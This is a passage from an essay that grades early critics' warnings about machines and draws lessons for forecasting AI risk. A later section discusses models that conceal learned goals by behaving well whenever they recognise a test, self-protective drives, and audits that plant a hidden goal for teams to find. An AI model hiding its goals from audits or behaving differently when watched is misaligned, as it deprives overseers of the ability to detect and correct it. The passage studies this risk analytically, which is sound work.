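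The forecast that Wiener gave a date for was wrong. He also claimed, without giving a date, that once the new industrial revolution was complete, an average person would have nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy". This claim is still undecided, because people still do much of the routine mental work he had in mind. The fact that it had not come true by 1969 is weak evidence about machines that can do far more than those of 1969. That fact is better evidence against the argument behind the claim, which assumed that people who lose one kind of work will not find another.

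### Gene-like memory and machines that listen

In February 1964 Wiener told U.S. News & World Report he had a hunch that engineers would use something like nucleic acids, the substances that make up genes, for computer memory within "the next decade or so", perhaps reading it with light of particular wavelengths. Scientists had begun to suspect that the brain stores memories in nucleic acids. Wiener admitted that much of the necessary research had scarcely started.

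By the mid-1970s computers were moving to silicon memory chips instead. The biology behind Wiener's hunch has not held up well either, since scientists now generally explain memory by changes in the connections between nerve cells. But the engineering idea had some merit. In 2012 Harvard researchers stored a whole book in synthetic DNA and read it back, though the method remains too slow and expensive for ordinary computers. Wiener was wrong about the date, but he shouldn't lose much credit for that because he called the idea a hunch.

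Weizenbaum asked of speech recognition systems, "Will they not be used primarily to spy on private communications?" He clearly expected the answer to be yes. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe software that America's National Security Agency used to turn recorded speech into searchable text. But a great many people use speech recognition to dictate messages, caption videos and give instructions to their phones.

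Whether he was wrong about "primarily" depends partly on what we count. He was plainly wrong if we count users, but only the intelligence agencies could say whether he was wrong about hours of speech processed, and they don't publish the figures. I would still call the claim wrong, because he was asking what the technology was for, and most people who choose to use it don't use it to spy.

| Claim or problem | Critic | Grade | Reason |
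| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | Wiener | Partial | Expected powerful people to use machines to control others, but overlooked lone attackers |
| Misuse | Weizenbaum | Partial | Expected harmful uses by governments and large companies, but not by individuals |
| Misuse | Butler, Turing, Good and Dreyfus | Miss | Did not raise it |
| Competitive pressure | Wiener | Partial | Explained why rivals cannot stop and how haste creates dangers, but in an arms race between states |
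| Competitive pressure | Butler | Partial | Saw that anyone who stops improving machines falls behind, but not that safety would suffer |
| Competitive pressure | Turing, Good, Dreyfus and Weizenbaum | Miss | Did not predict it |
| Mass unemployment by 1969 | Wiener | False alarm | Wrong: the machines came, but the unemployment did not |
| Most people will eventually have no work worth paying for | Wiener | Ungraded | Undecided: machines have not yet taken over routine mental work in general |
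| Computers will use gene-like memory by the mid-1970s | Wiener | False alarm | Early: it works in laboratories but not in ordinary computers |
| Speech recognition will serve mainly for spying | Weizenbaum | False alarm | Wrong about the main use, though spies do use it |

### The full scorecard

For each present problem, this table gives the best grade that any of the six critics earned:

| Present problem | Who came closest | Kind of claim | Grade |
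| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspecified objectives | Wiener | Mechanism | Hit |
| Wrong learned goals | Wiener | Mechanism, but about hidden methods, not new goals | Miss |
| Opacity | Turing and Wiener | Mechanism | Hit |
| Loss of control | Wiener and Butler | Mechanism | Partial |
| AI speeding up AI research | Good and Turing | Mechanism | Partial |
| Over-trust and emotional attachment | Weizenbaum | Mechanism | Hit |
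| Delegation without responsibility | Weizenbaum and Wiener | Mechanism, in support of a moral claim | Partial |
| Misuse | Wiener and Weizenbaum | Mechanism | Partial |
| Competitive pressure | Wiener and Butler | Mechanism | Partial |

The critics fully anticipated three of the nine problems, or 33 per cent. If partial grades count, they anticipated eight, or 89 per cent.

Both figures depend on the list of problems. Someone could reasonably combine misspecified objectives and wrong learned goals into one problem, "machines pursue the wrong goals", which would leave eight problems, all of which the critics anticipated at least in part. Adding racial and sexual bias in automated decisions to the original list would lower the figures to 30 and 80 per cent, because it is not among any of the six critics' main arguments. The figures also pool the work of six people. Wiener did best, with two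 hits and five partials, and nobody else had more than one hit.

### How many of the warnings came true?

A critic who warned of everything would anticipate every problem, so we also need to know what share of the warnings came true. Of the six critics' 20 scored warnings, four were hits, 13 were partials and three were false alarms. The false alarms were warnings about mass unemployment, speech recognition for spying, and large programs that nobody could change.

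That total counts two critics separately when they warned of the same problem. It leaves out claims about what computers could or could not do, such as Dreyfus's, and forecasts of new technology. Other ways of counting give different results:

| What counts as a claim | Claims | Hits | Hits and partials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each critic's warnings, counted separately | 20 | 4 (20%) | 17 (85%) |
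| Warnings of the same problem counted once, at the best grade | 11 | 3 (27%) | 8 (73%) |
| All graded claims, including limits and forecasts of technology | 28 | 6 (21%) | 19 (68%) |

All these shares are too high, because most of the warnings were on the list because they resembled a present problem. Wiener's 1950 book contains many other predictions. For instance, he doubted that the next generation would have enough big ideas to keep big laboratories going, but such laboratories have flourished since. If a more thorough search found ten more failures and no successes, the share of hits among the warnings would fall from 20 to 13 per cent, and the share of hits and partials combined from 85 to 57 per cent.

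## What the record implies for forecasting AI risk today

Four of the six critics' warnings were graded as hits, and all four described how a machine would fail without saying when. The critics' four graded forecasts with dates were all wrong. The critics may have reasoned well about how machines work but badly about timing. Or they may have written so much that later readers could pick out the lines that happened to fit. People who worry about AI today can copy the critics' method only if the first explanation is right.

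### Reasoning from a real machine

Wiener based his best-known warning on a working program, Samuel's checkers player, which had learned to beat its author. He asked what would happen if people let a machine of that kind run a war. Some of his friends expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but Wiener declined to make that prediction, writing that he was no chess expert. His friends were right, as a program called Belle earned the title of master 23 years later, in 1983. Wiener was less cautious about factories, and the mass unemployment he expected within 20 years did not arrive.

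The other accurate predictions also came from people who had worked with a machine. Turing had tried to teach one before he wrote that a learning machine's teacher would not know what was going on inside it, and Weizenbaum had watched people confide in ELIZA. Butler and Good had no comparable machine to study, and their warnings were only partly correct.

But experience with a machine is not enough to forecast its risks. Samuel knew the checkers program better than anyone, yet he reached the opposite conclusion to Wiener. He had been able to study its play at leisure, and he expected the makers of more dangerous machines to understand them too. Wiener considered the same program but asked what would happen if nobody had time to study it. His forecast probably depended more on that question than on the program itself.

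Warnings without dates also have an unfair advantage, because no deadline can prove them wrong. Wiener's claim about badly stated purposes had 65 years to come true, while his forecast of unemployment had 20. In 1981, neither would have seemed accurate. An undated warning can still turn out wrong if it states the conditions under which a problem should appear. Weizenbaum gave no date for his warning that large programs without a theory would become almost impossible to change, but such programs now exist, and developers replace them within months.

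### The hindsight objection

Suppose Wiener's books and articles contain 500 remarks about the future, and each has a 2 per cent chance of resembling, by luck, something a reader in 2026 knows about. That reader would find about ten apparent predictions, and quoting only those would make Wiener look prescient. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* credits him with "impressive foresight" for realising that cybernetics and the computer together had enormous social and ethical implications. Wiener's claim is too broad to grade, because it is hard to imagine what could have disproved it.

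Luck is a poor explanation for a claim that someone repeats for years and supports with examples. Wiener warned about badly stated purposes in 1949 and was still working out the consequences in 1963. Luck could more easily explain Turing's remark that a learning machine's teacher would often not know what was going on inside it, which he made in passing in a paper mostly about something else.

Readers can also put modern meanings into old words. Samuel's reply is a problem for Wiener's admirers because Samuel was an expert who read the 1960 article when it was new, and he attacked it largely as a claim that machines have a will. He may have misread it, or the point about badly stated purposes may have been less plain then than it is now, when readers come to the article looking for it. Wiener made that point easier to miss by putting it close to a comparison of machines with clever slaves.

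When Muehlhauser reviewed past AI forecasts, he judged Dreyfus's 1965 paper largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and guessed that he would have found it compelling at the time. But he acknowledged that he would never know what it was like to read the paper without knowing how the next 50 years turned out.

Muehlhauser's reading of Dreyfus also shows how hindsight can influence the way a prediction is interpreted. Dreyfus often wrote that some task was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser treats this as sloppy wording for a digital computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the day, a narrower claim that proved right. A reader in 1965 had less reason to prefer that interpretation, and Dreyfus's advice to consider non-digital machines in the long run counts against it.

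The critics' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had read some of the same things. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler when they wrote about machines taking control, and Turing added little to Butler's argument except his own authority. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener on programs that nobody understands, but the critics' agreement on this problem is closer to independent confirmation because each brought new evidence. Turing reasoned from teaching a machine, Wiener from checkers and Weizenbaum from military software.

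### The 2014 study

One defence against hindsight is to settle what a claim means before grading it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed a method for doing this and applied it to five well-known cases. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Find the most reasonable version of the claim that could prove false, without strengthening or weakening it to suit your own side. From Lucas's argument that no machine is equivalent to a mind, for example, they extracted the more modest prediction that self-reference would be a problem for advanced AI systems.
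2. State the assumptions that the predictor left out.
3. Check the claim against evidence. If it extends a trend, imagine that history had gone a little differently and ask whether the trend would have survived.
4. Ask whether anyone could be good at this kind of prediction. Experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and forecasting AI is neither repetitive nor quick to give feedback.

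The first step leaves room for the hindsight bias it should prevent. Searle's Chinese room argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind it. They marked one of these, that symbolic AI would not succeed, as correct. By 2014 they already knew that symbolic AI had declined, which made the prediction easy to find.

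Their most striking result came from comparing Dreyfus with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the document that gave AI its name. In it, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed a computer for IBM, asked for ten men and two months. They hoped to make a significant advance on getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for people and improve themselves. The proposal looked like a reliable forecast because they knew computing, had divided the problem into parts and could point to earlier successes. Dreyfus had no background in computing and ridiculed the people who did.

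Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the proposal was very wrong and that Dreyfus was "astoundingly prescient", although he pushed his predictions to extremes. They thought computer scientists should have accepted that he might be right and watched whether the cycle of success and disappointment he described continued. They did not think people in 1965 should simply have believed him, since outsiders are usually mistaken. More generally, they found that all the predictors were overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert intuition.

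Five cases are too few to support much of a general rule, especially because the researchers chose them for being famous. A forecast can become famous because it proved strikingly right or wrong, and ordinary forecasts may be easier to judge in advance.

Their most careful test was of the predictions for 2009 in a book the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. They divided these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order. Of the volunteers' assessments, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true". In one of his own counts, Kurzweil had counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct, or 94 per cent. The same procedure would be a good test of Wiener. A researcher could take every prediction in one of his books, remove his name, and give them to graders with no stake in his reputation.

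### Every score has a date

Even impartial graders can judge a forecast only by what has happened so far. In 1981 Samuel returned to his 1960 dispute with Wiener and called Wiener's fears largely unjustified, but few learning machines did anything important at the time. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had successfully completed the Dartmouth tasks "even today", although computers could already beat everyone at chess and translate most passages understandably. Twelve years later, machines use language fluently and solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. The Dartmouth proposal was far too optimistic about what ten men could do in a summer, but as a forecast it no longer looks so much worse than Dreyfus's paper.

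The same study used the Riemann hypothesis as its example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. The researchers thought that if building a true AI was about as hard, forecasts of its arrival would be even less reliable. Mathematicians used AI to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

Writing in 2018, Chauvet described a 30-year cycle of early success, philosophical criticism and stagnation, with a third round of criticism just beginning. Anyone who relied on that cycle would have expected progress to stall shortly before language models began to advance rapidly. In about 2023, an article in Freethink concluded that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true". Today's favourable assessments of the early critics could later look just as wrong, for instance if developers learn to train machines whose objectives are rarely misspecified.

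### Too early, then too late

Muehlhauser found that selective quotation is partly responsible for the conclusion, often drawn from the 1960s, that AI researchers always promise too much. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. A 1970 magazine article quoted Minsky as promising machines with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so, and the article contained many other errors.

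A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of when the field expected machines to have adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The last group was the largest, and it was right that this would not happen before 2022.

More recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are some of his comparisons, of which the first two forecasts were his own:

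| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
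| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was 2054. Todd had given such a result only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He thinks he was wrong partly because he didn't trust that the faster progress since 2024 would continue.

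AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. The website logs the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and four were wrong. The misses included predictions by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

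Both records can be accurate, because Todd mostly graded numbers that forecasters gave to set questions, while the website collects bold statements that attracted attention. Five cases are too few to support an average, but they suggest why the records differ. Three of the four misses were about how people would use AI at work, including a prediction that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, while the hit was about what AI could do in a test.

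*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to become agents and companies to shape what chatbots say about their feelings. He wrongly expected the internet to divide into ideological camps, and he feared more AI propaganda than appeared. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he worked on, has been roughly right about technology, but in the scenario China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and in reality they still compete.

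### Did anyone listen?

A correct warning is of little use if the people who could act on it never hear it or don't believe it. Wiener's 1949 essay for *The New York Times* is an extreme case. According to Freethink, the editor asked for a second draft, then for the first one back so that he could combine them, and Wiener declined. Markoff (2013) called the essay a vision that "never saw the light of day".

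Wiener's other warnings did reach the public. Newspapers reported his 1959 lecture, and Samuel's reply shows that at least one prominent AI researcher had read the resulting article. But Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field's founders had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to separate their work from Wiener's cybernetics. If so, AI researchers had a professional reason to treat his concerns as outside their field.

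Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly answered even Dreyfus, who was writing directly about their work, and often misrepresented his claims when they did. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, thought the field might have acted on some of Dreyfus's comments much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

Later researchers seem to have reinvented much of Wiener's argument. Armstrong and colleagues credit the view that AI systems would behave dangerously unless programmed exceptionally well to Minsky and to two recent writers on AI risk, Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Armstrong and colleagues cite Weizenbaum but neither Wiener nor Good. By 2026 the main international report on AI safety cited both men as early voices on loss of control. Wiener may well have become an authority on the problem after others had worked it out again.

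Developers now do some of what he recommended, such as having experts correct a machine whose task nobody can fully define. That is weak evidence of his influence, since anyone with the same problem might think of the same solution. His clearest influence was on Weizenbaum, another critic.

### Rules for judging forecasts

A claim about how AI could fail deserves attention if someone can point to an existing machine that already fails this way on a small scale, and can say which condition would make the failure worse. Whoever makes the claim should also say what evidence would count against it. Even then, the claim is a better guide to what may go wrong than to how often it will happen or how much harm it will do. Wiener was right that a machine can score well on a measure without serving the purpose behind it, but the damage so far has been far smaller than in his examples.

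Such claims are conditional, and people have little practice at scoring conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can also estimate how the result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can answer conditional ones.

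A claim about what AI cannot do should name the method it applies to. In 1965, the claim that nobody could do a given task by writing rules was worth taking seriously. The broader claim that no digital computer could do it needed an argument that also covered methods nobody had yet tried. Shannon was more careful in 1961, when he suggested that efficient machines for translation and pattern recognition "may" need a design in which no single component has a simple, describable function. That is a fair description of a neural network.

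Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level need wide margins in both directions. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that those of experts and non-experts varied about equally. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Forecasters in the 1960s expected progress too soon, but those of 2025 expected it too late, so the early failures are not a reason to add decades to every forecast. Extending measured trends has worked fairly well for predicting what machines will be able to do a year or two ahead, but much less well for predicting how societies will respond.

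The value of an insider's dismissal of a warning depends on whether it answers the claim the critic made. Samuel denied that machines have a will, but Wiener's bottle factory example did not depend on their having one. Papert, by contrast, found a false premise in Dreyfus's argument about all digital computers, and that part of his reply has held up well. Insiders also disagree with one another. Shannon was as eminent as anyone in the field, and in 1961 he thought that attempts to simulate thought had met with only qualified success. A reader who heard only from Simon and Minsky would have wrongly concluded that the whole profession was optimistic.

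Outsiders' dismissals need the same scrutiny. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Could a learned goal stay hidden?

Many safety researchers now warn that a model may learn a goal in training that its developers do not notice, because the model behaves well whenever they look. This is a claim about a mechanism, and the mechanism is fairly clear. Training rewards behaviour, so two models with different goals can earn the same score if those goals lead to the same behaviour. The agent that went to the coin's usual location looked perfectly trained until somebody moved the coin. That agent was not hiding anything, but a model that recognises tests could deliberately hide its goal by behaving well during them.

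In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues found it nearly certain that a system could develop such drives, but unproven that most systems would. The same distinction is useful in judging whether AI models will develop lasting, concealed goals. Laboratory models have already acquired aims that nobody rewarded, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so both parts of the mechanism exist. There is much less evidence that models in ordinary use combine them into such a goal.

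The claim that a model is hiding a goal could become impossible to refute. If good behaviour counts as evidence that the goal is well hidden, nothing could count against the claim. Butler's argument had the same problem, because it treated people's refusal to destroy their machines as proof that they were already enslaved. Researchers can avoid this by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to find it. Anthropic did so in 2025, and three of four teams found the goal. The fourth team could talk to the model but could not inspect its weights or training data.

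Results like these make it possible to calculate how much a clean audit should reduce concern. Suppose 100 models in 1,000 have a hidden goal, and audits catch three quarters of them without any false alarms. Of the 925 models that pass, 25 still have a hidden goal, or 2.7 per cent. If models can recognise an audit and only a quarter of those with hidden goals are caught, 75 of the 975 that pass have one, or 7.7 per cent. The real numbers are unknown, and a goal that arose by accident may be harder to find than one that researchers planted. But an audit can change how worried a reasonable person should be, which Butler's argument could not.

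A convincing case for dismissing the risk would have to show that training reliably produces the intended goal, or that people can read a model's goals from its internal workings. The coin experiment is evidence against the first claim. On the second, Anthropic had full access to Claude Mythos 5 and still had to withdraw its first explanation of what the model believed. This evidence doesn't show when the danger will arrive, or that it is certain to.

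### Will institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

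Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may make drug discovery much faster, but clinical trials take years. Suppose discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. A machine that discovered drugs instantly would shorten the process from twelve years to eight, and only changes to the trials could shorten it further. They therefore think people should ask how to make testing faster, rather than ignore the delay or treat it as permanent.

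The historical record gives this argument some support. Wiener expected automatic machines to cause mass unemployment, but they were introduced without causing it. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. But the leading AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, so customers have been quicker to pay for AI than many people thought. If forecasts about politics and society fail more often than forecasts about technology, that is also a reason to be cautious about Kapoor and colleagues' forecast.

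Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest where a change needs many people's cooperation. A drug company needs regulators, doctors and patients to cooperate, but a criminal who uses AI to break into computers does not. Slow institutions can therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its harms. The researchers partly allow for this, since they want society to become more resilient and do not rely only on aligning AI models.

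AI research is another possible exception, because a company can change how its own laboratory works without asking anyone. On this point, Kapoor and colleagues rely on a different claim, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

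Kapoor and colleagues state this limit carefully. They say that agents cannot do open-ended research "yet", and they plan to repeat the tests with better models, so they will find out if they are wrong. But Todd also expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which was one reason he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of a major mathematical result by the end of 2027. His mistake does not refute Kapoor and colleagues, because mathematical proofs are easy to check, but it is a reason not to count on the gap they describe lasting.

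The broader claim about institutions is harder to grade because it includes no numbers. It would be easier to test if it included a forecast of how much faster a particular field, such as drug development, would become by 2030 under its present rules, and the speed that would prove the forecast wrong.
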